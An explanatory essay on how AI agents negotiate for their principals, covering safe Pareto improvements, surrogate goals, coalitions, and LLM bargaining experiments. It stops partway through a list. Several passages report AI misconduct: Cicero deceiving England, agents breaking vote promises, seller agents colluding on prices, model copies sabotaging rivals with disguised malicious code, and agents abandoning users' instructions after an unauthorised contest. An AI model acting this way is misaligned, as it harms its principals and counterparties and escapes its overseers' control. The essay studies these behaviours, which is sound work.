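In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same desert, and each sends a representative to deal with the other. A representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. A country without an army does so badly against one with an army that both would always bring one. The table gives the payoffs when both bring armies, with the first country's payoff first.

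| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| First country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither brings an army, the payoffs are the same except that each country gets 1 when both make demands. The governments therefore tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to act as if each country would still get −3 when both make demands. Each government's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, because otherwise either country could gain by sending its army.

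Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

The new game looks just like the old one to the representatives. Where they would both have demanded the desert and started a war, they now both demand it without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The payoffs for all other outcomes stay the same, and neither government needs to know how likely war was.

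The second assumption is easier to doubt. A representative who knows that no war can follow might demand the desert more readily, despite the −3 in the instructions. If both representatives would otherwise have refrained and both now make demands, neither country is worse off, since two demands also give each country 1. But if only one representative becomes bolder, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0, so the improvement is no longer safe.

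### How hard they are to find

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement, using only their two assumptions, is NP-complete even with two players, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The difficult step is matching the actions that agents might choose with other actions that give everyone at least as much. In the desert game, two of each side's four actions survive, so there are only 144 ways to match them, but this number grows very quickly as more actions survive.

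The search becomes much easier if the principals can invent the actions. Their agents choose between meaningless tokens, and the principals decide in advance what each combination of tokens will lead to. A computer then only has to look for an outcome that might occur and that is worse for everyone than some other outcome or a lottery between outcomes. It can do this in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game.

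In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let principals also burn money, pay each other or sell a bet to an outsider. The bet would work well in the machine-part game, where the seller's commitment to a price of 90 can collide with the buyer's commitment to 70.

Before the talks, the two principals promise that if both agents commit, they will trade at 80 anyway and give the whole surplus of 40 to an investor. A collision is still worth 0 to each principal, so the agents have the same reasons to avoid it as before and don't have to pretend that anything is worse than it is. In that game's equilibrium, a collision happens a quarter of the time, so the promise is worth 10 on average. The investor pays 10 in advance, and each principal keeps 5 whatever happens. Each principal's average gain rises from 15 to 20, the same as if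 every negotiation ended in a sale.

This works only if selling the promise doesn't change how the agents play. The investor must have no influence on the talks, and the principals shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, because the price would reveal how likely the investor thinks a collision is.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe improvements were substantially more common and more valuable when players could burn money or make payments than under earlier methods. But payments also worsened what Oesterheld and Conitzer call the *selection problem*, the difficulty of agreeing on which improvement to adopt, because any money one player receives comes from the other.

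### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether each player would choose a safe improvement on its own. Their players have beliefs about each other, which may be wrong, and try to maximise their average payoff given those beliefs. Each submits a program that can read the other's program. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and works as follows:

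1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

In one example, two assistants must schedule a meeting. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each principal 1, and no meeting gives each 0. If one default program insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, there is no meeting. Each principal gets 1 instead if both programs propose slot 3 as a fallback.

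The same method could replace a war with a lottery. In the earlier dispute over territory, state A could expect 50 from fighting and state B could expect 30. If their negotiators fail to agree, the states could hold a lottery that gives A the same 60% chance of getting the territory as a war would. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, because neither suffers the losses of fighting.

A player loses nothing by using a renegotiation program, as long as nobody punishes it for being willing to renegotiate. If the programs propose different improvements, the player gets the same result as it would have without renegotiation. But the selection problem returns, because each side may hold out for the improvement it likes best.

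DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome in both. They prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players will always be willing to use programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome (one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other). In the scheduling example, this guarantee is 1 for each principal. A player can safely offer a fallback at this level because the other side gets no more from it than it would by giving in completely, so the fallback doesn't reward aggressive bargaining.

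The guarantee would be useless in the ordinary sale of the machine part. Every price from 60 to 100 is efficient, so the worst efficient outcome gives a side 0, the same as if the talks failed. The guarantee matters when failed talks would leave a side worse off than giving in completely, as can happen in a war or when someone carries out a threat.

It also depends on programs that can read each other precisely, and on players who are certain the other side won't punish them for offering these fallbacks. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, points out that the algorithm offers its fallback even to programs that have become more aggressive, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the agenda says this still needs a formal check.

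### What has to hold for threats to move

Renegotiation needs two willing sides. A business owner can adopt a surrogate goal alone, but the rival still has to choose the harmless threat. The argument that it will do so has four premises:

1. The agent responds to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat of adverts.
2. The rival believes this.
3. Burning the money costs the rival no more than the adverts would.
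4. The surrogate goal doesn't attract additional threats.

*Implementing surrogate goals* tested the first premise on language models. GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its business directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn an equal amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

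The models could only give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. A perfect surrogate goal would make a model give in to a threat of burning exactly as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat.

In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to anything, so they would have passed without a surrogate goal. Even strong models were often as likely to give in to pointless threats as to real ones. The researchers suggest this is because, in the text models learn from, people who make strange threats usually have reason to expect them to work. An agent that gives in to pointless threats is easy to exploit, because a rival can make whichever threat is easiest for it to carry out. To correct both tendencies, the researchers gave the models the advice about silly and serious threats described earlier, so the main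 results don't show how models respond to threats by default.

The researchers compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, in which they trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses. In the third, ordinary code called the model three times:

1. *Detect*: the model decides whether the message threatens to burn money.
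2. *Translate*: if it does, the model rewrites the message as the ordinary threat it replaces.
3. *Respond*: the model answers the rewritten message, without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.

The separation matters because a model with information that the burning is harmless may be less likely to give in. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond to both threats the same way.

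| Method | Match with the response to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | A little over 5%, or over 10% without written reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9% |
| Detect, translate, respond | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from being burned but nobody had made a threat. A badly designed surrogate goal might lead an agent to campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-step method had the fewest side effects because it leaves a message unchanged unless it detects a threat to burn money. It also had little or no effect on tests of general ability. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, apparently mostly because it more often refused to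 answer.

The three-step method worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which often refused to translate the threat, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. It refused perhaps because translating means writing out a threat to harm someone. The researchers tested fine-tuning only on GPT-3.5, using up to 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. Training on GPT-3.5's own answers worked better than training on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

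The models date from about 2024. Newer ones may follow a simple prompt more reliably, but they may also be more likely to detect that burning money harms nobody. Real negotiations offer more than two responses. For example, an owner could answer negative adverts with positive ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment included no threatening agent, so it can't show whether a rival would adapt to the surrogate goal by switching threats.

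### Whether a rival would choose the harmless threat

A rival may not believe that the agent has a surrogate goal. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people infer what an agent wants from what it does. An agent that regularly spends money to protect its business clearly cares about it. A good surrogate goal never affects the agent's behaviour outside threats, so rivals see no such evidence of it. The owner also has a reason to cheat. Once rivals threaten only to burn money, secretly telling the agent to refuse saves the owner $200 each time the agent would have yielded.

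Baumann's answer is to build AI systems whose goals others can inspect, perhaps by running a faithful simulation of the agent. This requires a way to verify the agent's instructions. If the rival remains unconvinced, it will threaten adverts, and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate goal, leaving the owner no worse off.

Even a rival that believes the agent has the surrogate goal may threaten adverts. If both threats cost the rival $100 and work equally often, it is indifferent between them and could choose adverts, the harmful option, out of habit or spite. The owner can give the rival a reason to prefer the harmless threat by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of adverts. But a rival that doesn't know about the surrogate goal may go on threatening adverts, and the agent will refuse more threats that do real harm when carried out.

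The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper instead. For example, the agent could treat the rival burning $95 as equivalent to the rival spending $100 on adverts. This is enough only if the owner knows the adverts' net cost to the rival. If the adverts would also bring the rival $30 of new business, their net cost is $70, and the rival will prefer them to burning $95. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models this problem for a threatener that privately knows how much it would lose from each threat, including any damage to its reputation.

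The owner could allow for this by having the agent treat the burning of only $60 as equivalent to the adverts. But that would encourage more threats. A second rival might gain only $60 if the business left the market, and get no new customers from adverts. With a 60% chance that the agent yields, threatening $100 of adverts would lose this rival $4 on average, so it wouldn't make the threat. But threatening to burn $60 would gain it $12 on average.

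Each new threat costs the owner $120 on average, and moving an existing threat from adverts to burning saves $200. The cheaper surrogate goal is therefore worthwhile only if it attracts fewer than five new threats for every three it deflects. The owner would have to estimate this ratio in advance, although surrogate goals were appealing partly because they seemed to require no such forecast.

A rival could also combine the two threats to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that burning $200 counts for more than burning $100. The rival can then make a bigger threat without adding adverts.

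A principal that no longer fears carried-out threats may bargain harder, and its counterparties may then refuse to cooperate with the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that would rule this out. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the safe improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60% of the surplus, but would have demanded 50% had it expected no safe improvement, meets only the first condition. Researchers have not settled whether the second is necessary. If it is, principals may need to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments.

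Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a surrogate goal is better than the agent's usual way of responding to threats. An owner who can credibly commit to a surrogate goal might also be able to commit to refusing every threat, and the argument doesn't show which would be better. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements.

### When a threat affects someone else

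Negative advertising can hurt people other than its target. If the business pays its landlord a share of its sales, for example, the adverts would cost the landlord money too, and the landlord might press the owner to give in. Burning $100 wouldn't affect the landlord. The rival may therefore get better results by threatening adverts, even if the owner's agent treats the two threats alike. *Implementing surrogate goals* leaves this case for future work, because it isn't obvious what an equivalent harmless threat would be.

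Baumann describes a similar problem for Alice's family, who also want her to live. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one goal pressures only one relative, whereas a threat to kill Alice pressures them all. The family could avoid this by sharing a surrogate goal, and so could the landlord and the business owner.

But a landlord with 20 tenants shares some interests with each of them, and wouldn't want to face every threat aimed at any one of them. Baumann's solution is to choose surrogate goals that overlap to the same degree as the original goals. That would require many principals to coordinate on a set of arbitrary goals, and some might do better by deviating. For instance, a principal that picks a rarer surrogate goal than the others may receive fewer threats.

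## Negotiations with three or more parties

Getting many principals to share a surrogate goal is hard partly because each might do better by abandoning it. The same problem arises in any negotiation with more than two parties. If one of two parties refuses, neither gets a deal, but with three parties, two can make a deal and leave the third with nothing.

### A division that always comes undone

Suppose three small manufacturers, A, B and C, can get a bulk discount only if at least two of them order together. The discount is worth 90 in total, whether two or three order. Each manufacturer sends an agent to negotiate how to divide the 90.

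A *coalition* is a subset of the parties that makes an agreement among its own members. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by acting alone. In the machine-part sale, every price from 60 to 100 is in the core, because neither side can gain anything without the other.

The manufacturers' core is empty. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be their shares. A and B could get 90 without C, so they will stay only if *a* + *b* is at least 90. For the same reason, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* must each be at least 90. Adding the three conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 270, so the shares would have to total at least 135, but there is only 90 to divide.

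Some pair can therefore upset any division. The party with the largest share has at least 30, and the other two can cut it out and split that share. If all three start with 30, A and B can leave C out and take 45 each. C can then offer A 50 and keep 40. B now has nothing, so it can offer C 45 and keep 45. That leaves A with nothing, so A has a reason to make a new offer. Each offer benefits both parties to it, so more capable agents wouldn't end the sequence.

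A deadline, a binding signature or a rule about who proposes when can end the bargaining, and that rule may determine the outcome. Economists call dividing a sum by proposals and votes *legislative bargaining*, and *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) works through a three-round version. In the manufacturers' case, suppose A, B and C each make one proposal, in that order. A proposal passes with two votes, and if all three fail, A gets 30, B gets 20 and C gets 10.

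1. In the last round, C needs one more vote. B's is the cheaper, so C offers B 20, keeps 70 and leaves A with nothing.
2. A foresees this and will vote for almost anything in the second round. B therefore gives A next to nothing and keeps nearly all of the 90.
3. C foresees that, so in the first round A can buy C's vote for next to nothing and keep nearly all of the 90 itself.

People seldom reason that far ahead. In the laboratory experiment that accompanies the theory, divisions became more equal as the game became more complex.

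Language models also change sides often. In *NomicLaw* (2025), language-model agents proposed rules, argued for them and voted. They switched their votes in 58% of rounds on average. The agents had no money to divide, so the result is only loosely comparable to the manufacturers' problem.

### Why a fair division may not be stable

If no division is stable, the manufacturers might settle for a fair one. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each party its average contribution. To find the *Shapley value*, imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each with the amount its arrival adds. For *n* parties, where *v*(*S*) is what coalition *S* can get alone, party *i* receives the sum, over all coalitions *S* that exclude it, of

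|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Three manufacturers can arrive in six orders. The second to arrive adds 90 and the other two add nothing. Each manufacturer comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 90 × 2/6 = 30. Shapley proved that no other rule distributes the whole gain, treats interchangeable parties alike, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and, when two games are added together, gives each party the sum of its shares in the two games.

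The 30/30/30 division is fair by this standard, but A and B can still leave C out. A fair division can be unstable even when a stable division exists. Suppose only A has an account with the supplier, so every joint order must include A.

| Who must agree | Divisions in the core (A, B, C) | Shapley value (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Any two | None | 30, 30, 30 |
| A and one other | 90, 0, 0 | 60, 15, 15 |
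| All three | Every division of the 90 | 30, 30, 30 |

In the second row, A adds 90 in the four of six arrival orders where it doesn't come first, so its Shapley value is 60. Under that division A and B hold 75 together, but they could get 90 by dropping C. C would respond by accepting less, then B would, and so on until A had everything. The Shapley value counts coalitions that might have formed, while the core depends only on what each coalition could take now.

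### Paying one party to abandon another

In the manufacturers' example, all the gain goes to the negotiating parties, but an outsider can also profit by splitting a group. Suppose a market has two buyers, and a second supplier will enter only if it can sell to both. Its entry would save each buyer 10. The existing seller gains 15 if it keeps the second supplier out, which it can do by signing an exclusive contract with just one buyer.

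Together, the buyers would demand 20 to give up the new supplier, which is more than exclusion is worth to the seller. So the seller pays only one buyer, and pays it just over 10. That buyer comes out slightly ahead, the seller gains almost 5, and the other buyer loses 10 without compensation. The three parties together are 5 worse off. Economists call this a *divide-and-conquer* offer. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley described this kind of exclusion in *Naked Exclusion* (1991), and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later analysed what happens when the seller can make each buyer a different offer.

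The seller may not even need to pay 10. If it approaches the buyers in turn, the first knows that if it refuses, the seller will offer the second just over 10 and the second will accept. The first buyer therefore gains nothing by refusing and will sign for a payment close to zero. Each buyer then loses about 10.

A loyal and capable agent doesn't prevent this, because signing is the right choice for the buyer who gets the offer. The second buyer could stop it by making a counteroffer. The seller will pay at most 15, and the first buyer gets 10 from the new supplier if it refuses, so the second buyer needs to add just over 5. It then keeps almost 5 of its own 10. To do this, the second buyer has to learn of the seller's offer in time, be able to contact the first buyer, and make a promise of payment that the first buyer can rely on.

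A seller that uses software can negotiate with both buyers at once and tell each that the other is about to sign. If a buyer's agent believes this, it no longer sees the new supplier as an alternative and will sign for a payment close to zero. So an agent needs to ask what its refusal would be worth if the other buyer also refused, and whether it can find out.

### Votes, private deals and invented parties

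If a deal needs all three manufacturers rather than any two, the core is no longer empty and contains every possible division. The others can't leave a manufacturer out, but any one manufacturer can block a deal. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested both effects with three agents, each told to get the most for its own group. One agent chose the final offer, all three voted, and each group received a known fallback payoff if the vote failed.

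In 12 games with conflicting interests, GPT-4.1 chose among eight plans, exactly one of which benefited all three groups. Each game ran under two message conditions, giving 24 offers per voting rule. Fifteen offers passed under majority rule, and each left at least one group with fewer points than its fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone, so the veto protected the weakest group mostly by preventing agreement.

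A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then played 60 simpler games that required a unanimous vote. In one, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42. The second agent asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The first agent, which controlled the offer, instead proposed 77, 33 and 71. The second agent voted it down, so all three groups got the fallback. Someone who saw only the vote would blame the second agent, although it had suggested a deal that was better for all three groups than the fallback.

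Ali then showed a copy of the proposing agent how many groups would gain from each plan. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so an agent choosing at random would have proposed one of them about half the time. The improvement therefore came more from less overreaching than from skilled negotiation. Across both versions of the 60 games, voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed all 83 of the others.

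Private messages allow side deals about votes. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) let agents in a hierarchical game message each other privately, including while they campaigned to become manager. Agents kept only 18% of the promises to reward a vote that the researchers could trace from start to finish, so an agent that gives up its vote for a private promise may get nothing in return. Claude and Qwen agents each sent about 19 deal-making messages per 100 agent-rounds, compared with 0.5 for GPT-4o agents.

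One party can also pose as several. Suppose C registers a second agent under another name, and the rule requires a majority of all registered agents, which is now three of four. A and B can't pass anything without C, while C needs only one of them. This puts C in A's position in the second row of the table, where the indispensable party's Shapley value is 60. A mediator who divided the 90 equally among the four names would give C 45. Under unanimity, the extra name gives C no more voting power because C already has a veto. A platform that checks who is behind each agent removes the advantage.

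### Greedy and adversarial agents in a six-party game

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) adapts an exercise used to teach negotiation. Six parties discuss a construction project, such as an airport. One proposes it, another controls the budget, and the rest include environmentalists and other affected groups. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total score it needs to accept a deal. About 55 deals satisfy at least five parties, including the proposer and the budget holder, who both have vetoes. After 24 turns of discussion, the proposer makes the final offer.

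The researchers told most agents to compromise. They told a greedy agent to maximise its own score while still seeking a deal, and an adversarial agent to sabotage the talks by isolating another party. The researchers chose the victim in some runs and let the agent choose in others. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiment with two other models. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an acceptable deal.

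| Behaviour | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromise | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| One greedy party | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Greedy proposer | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two greedy parties | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| Adversary chooses its victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Adversary with a set victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

A greedy proposer lowered the success rate for all three models. Other disruptive parties lowered it for GPT-4 but often not for the newer models, and sometimes raised it. Each figure comes from about 20 games, so chance could explain a gap like the one between 81 and 57, but almost certainly not the one between 81 and 27. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may concede earlier when one of them is plainly greedy.

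The effect on the target was more consistent. When Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the adversary a target, the target scored lower in the final deal, and the attack worked best when the adversary's preferences matched those of the two parties with vetoes. The target also scored lower in the replication. A group can therefore reach as many deals as before while one member does worse in them, and a success rate doesn't measure that loss.

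A weak agent can hurt the other parties as well as its own principal. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as proposer, the success rate fell from 81% to 50%, and everyone was worse off. In a two-party sale, by contrast, the counterparty usually gains what a weak agent gives away.

These results are weaker evidence about negotiation than they first appear. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, noticed that the agents never vote. The software automatically counts a party as accepting any deal that meets its minimum, so only the proposer makes a decision, and the others can only try to persuade it. When García and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play the proposer alone, without messages from other agents, it found an acceptable deal in 80% to 90% of games, compared with 80% for six agents. The model could guess, for example, what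 an environmental group wants from the group's name.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of projects, each needing four votes, while one of them secretly aimed to make every negotiation fail. After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted one another and carried those ratings into the next. They identified the saboteur within a few games, but the ratings increased the rate of agreement, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents' instructions explained how to use them.

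A high rate of agreement was also misleading. Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5.4-mini reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but the rate of agreements in which some party accepted less than its own minimum was 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in only 47% of games but made no such mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini was much worse for the principals, despite reaching agreement more often.

### Deals that change the terms for others

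*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models agents choosing teammates and assumes that each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. This assumption fits teams working on separate tasks, but not the buyer who loses 10 because someone else signed an exclusive contract, or a country whose trading partners make a deal without it.

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and market shares once a year for five years. Software carries out the signed terms over 20 quarters. When an importer grants one partner a larger share, the other partners' shares shrink in proportion. Suppose an importer buys 10% of its machinery from country A and 45% each from B and C. If it promises A 30%, B and C drop to 35% each, although neither took part in the talks.

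An exporter can also promise more than it can produce. The simulation then rations the exporter's output among its partners, so a valid agreement may deliver less than the agreed amount. Agents based on GPT-4o-mini played for three countries against a different type of agent playing for the other three. An index of economic health, including growth, inflation and trade, measured their performance.

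| Agent | Proposals agreed | Final index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model with a prompt | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, which also profiles opponents, plans and reviews results | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to value. Their table supports this only partly, since it ranks the five agents in the same order on both measures. The sizes of the gaps fit the claim better, since TACTIC agreed only 5 points more often than the agent with memory but scored 8.6 points higher. When TACTIC could carry lessons from delivered trade through 20 games, it improved from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that forgot them reached 65.2. The simulation doesn't show how much of a country's gain came from better deals and how much came at the expense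 of those left out of them.

In climate talks and similar negotiations, the parties make many partial commitments. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) built test games from a climate negotiation exercise in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* and found that no method of choosing commitments did best in every game.

The best-known earlier experiment used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each command a European power. Players make private promises that nobody enforces, then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 researchers at Meta published Cicero, which predicted what every player would do, planned moves for itself and a partner, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 anonymous online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more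 than once.

Meta's researchers tried to make Cicero honest, but Peter Park and colleagues' 2024 survey of AI deception describes a game of Diplomacy in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then offered England its protection. The trick was possible because England couldn't see Cicero's private conversation with Germany. Persuasion may not explain most of Cicero's wins, however. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games and found that Cicero outplayed people through strategy but communicated less well than they did.

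### One agent with several principals

Several principals may share an agent, as when two firms use the same purchasing service. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this arrangement in *Common Agency* (1986). In their model, each principal separately offers the agent rewards that depend on the result, and the agent considers all the offers when choosing what to do.

Suppose a service books deliveries for two firms that share a loading dock. The first firm gains 10 if the delivery comes on Monday, and the second gains 6 if it comes on Thursday. Each promises the service's operator a payment for its preferred day. The second firm will pay up to 6, so the first must pay about 6 to get Monday and keeps about 4. The choice of day is efficient, but the operator earns about 6 only because its clients disagree. If the firms had agreed on a day between themselves, they could have kept that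 money.

The result is less favourable when the principals can't see what the agent does. Bernheim and Whinston proved that separate rewards then lead the agent to take the efficient action only if the principals, acting together, could have induced it at no greater cost than if they could see what the agent did.

Principals can't win over a language model with payment, so they compete through their instructions. If the shared agent favours whichever instruction is more urgent or more recent, each firm has a reason to write ever more insistent ones, and the result may depend little on the 10 and the 6. The firms can avoid this by agreeing beforehand how the agent should weigh their interests and having the operator lock that rule.

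Sharing an agent between opposing parties is riskier. An agent that acts for both the machine-part seller and the buyer knows the seller's limit of 60 and the buyer's limit of 100, and could propose 80 at once. But each principal has a reason to misstate its limit, because it knows how the agent will use the figure. The agent also can't keep the buyer's limit from the seller's representative, because it represents both sides.

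### One developer's model on several sides

Principals with separate agents may still depend on the same model. Their agents are then vulnerable to the same manipulative messages, and similar judgment can lead them all to make the same mistake. In one example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, yet all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

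Similar agents can predict each other's choices, which can help them cooperate but doesn't guarantee it. If both buyers in the exclusive-contract example used the same model and received the same offer, each agent could infer that the other would probably give the same answer, and both might refuse. The seller can prevent this inference by sending them different offers.

Cooperation among some parties may come at the expense of another. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

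Economic theory gives a reason to expect collusion among patient sellers. If *n* sellers share a profit of π each round, each gets π/*n*. A seller that undercuts the others takes almost all of π once, then earns nothing if they respond by pricing at cost from then on. With a discount factor of δ per round, sharing is worth π/(*n*(1 − δ)) to each seller, so it is better than undercutting whenever δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. More sellers make collusion harder, but agents that set prices every hour have discount factors far above both figures.

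Other language models have done the same. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their prompts affected how high prices went. These markets are simple, and Anthropic does not report an average markup. Matched prices are also hard to police, because there is no message that proves an agreement. The machine-part buyer should pay close to 60 when three suppliers each have costs of 60, but if the suppliers' agents match prices, the buyer may do no better than with one supplier.

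Agents can also settle conflicts in ways that go against their principals' interests. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling accounts and disguising malicious code as another agent's. In 120 runs per model, most conflicts between copies of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all, while 98% of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

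In many truces, the agents asked a person to intervene, which is what the principals would want. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a speed contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions to honour the result. The agent working in Rust had also looked for a test that would seem neutral while favouring Rust. The losers' principals had not authorised the contest or the surrender, yet a measure of peaceful outcomes would count both kinds of truce as successes.

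The developer may also have a stake in the outcome. If it takes a fee for each closed deal, as Causa Prima does, it earns money even from deals an agent should have refused. If it takes a percentage of the price, it earns more when prices are higher, and if it charges per word, it earns more from long talks. It may also hold records of both sides' private instructions. None of the experiments described here shows a developer biasing a negotiation for its own benefit, but they weren't designed to detect it. A bias of one unit in the price of a part worth 100 would be almost impossible to notice in a single sale but valuable over a million sales.

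A principal can reduce these risks by using a model from a different developer than its counterparty's, though both models may have learned from similar text. *NomicLaw* found that groups of different models retaliated less in their voting and changed coalitions more readily than groups of identical models. Mixing models may therefore weaken cartels but also make honest alliances less reliable.

### Do more parties protect a weak agent?

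An extra supplier protects a buyer with a weak agent, provided the agent compares the offers instead of taking the first. In the machine-part example, a second offer of 62 left the seller only 2 to bargain over. An extra buyer weakens the first buyer's position. If someone else values the seller's only part at 98, the price must be between 98 and 100, so the first buyer can gain at most 2, however good its agent is.

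For competition to protect the buyer, the suppliers must also not coordinate. A private channel between suppliers hurts the buyer, while in the exclusive-contract example a private channel between the buyers let the victim rescue itself. Whether secrecy helps a weak party therefore depends on whether that party is included in the private conversation.

Witnesses could also help by contradicting a liar. Anthropic tested this with an agent that chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it about the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy, while the weaker Sonnet models, which most needed the witnesses, made less use of them and fell to 62%.

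Groups of agents also overlook facts that only one member knows. In another of the company's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. By contrast, Sarker and colleagues' agents knew who the saboteur was but didn't act on it.

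Using a veto takes less skill than detecting lies or building alliances. In Ali's games, even agents that made poor proposals almost never voted badly, because they could see their own payoff next to the fallback. When agents had to work out more complicated scores, as GPT-5.4-mini did without its reasoning mode, some voted for deals that hurt their principals. Ordinary code that compares each offer with the principal's minimum would prevent this.

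Under majority rule, neither the code nor a better model helps a party that the others can do without. Before sending an agent, a principal can check whether it is in this position by working out what the other parties could get without it. If they would lose little by leaving it out, a veto, a binding pact with others in the same position or a separate deal beforehand would help it more than a stronger negotiator.

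## What makes an agreement hold after it is signed

A principal whose agent wins a good price still has to receive what the other side promised. An agreement is *robust* if it passes four tests:

- *Authority*: each agent had its principal's permission to accept the terms.
- *Shared meaning*: the terms mean the same thing to both sides.
- *Incentive*: neither side gains by breaking the agreement.
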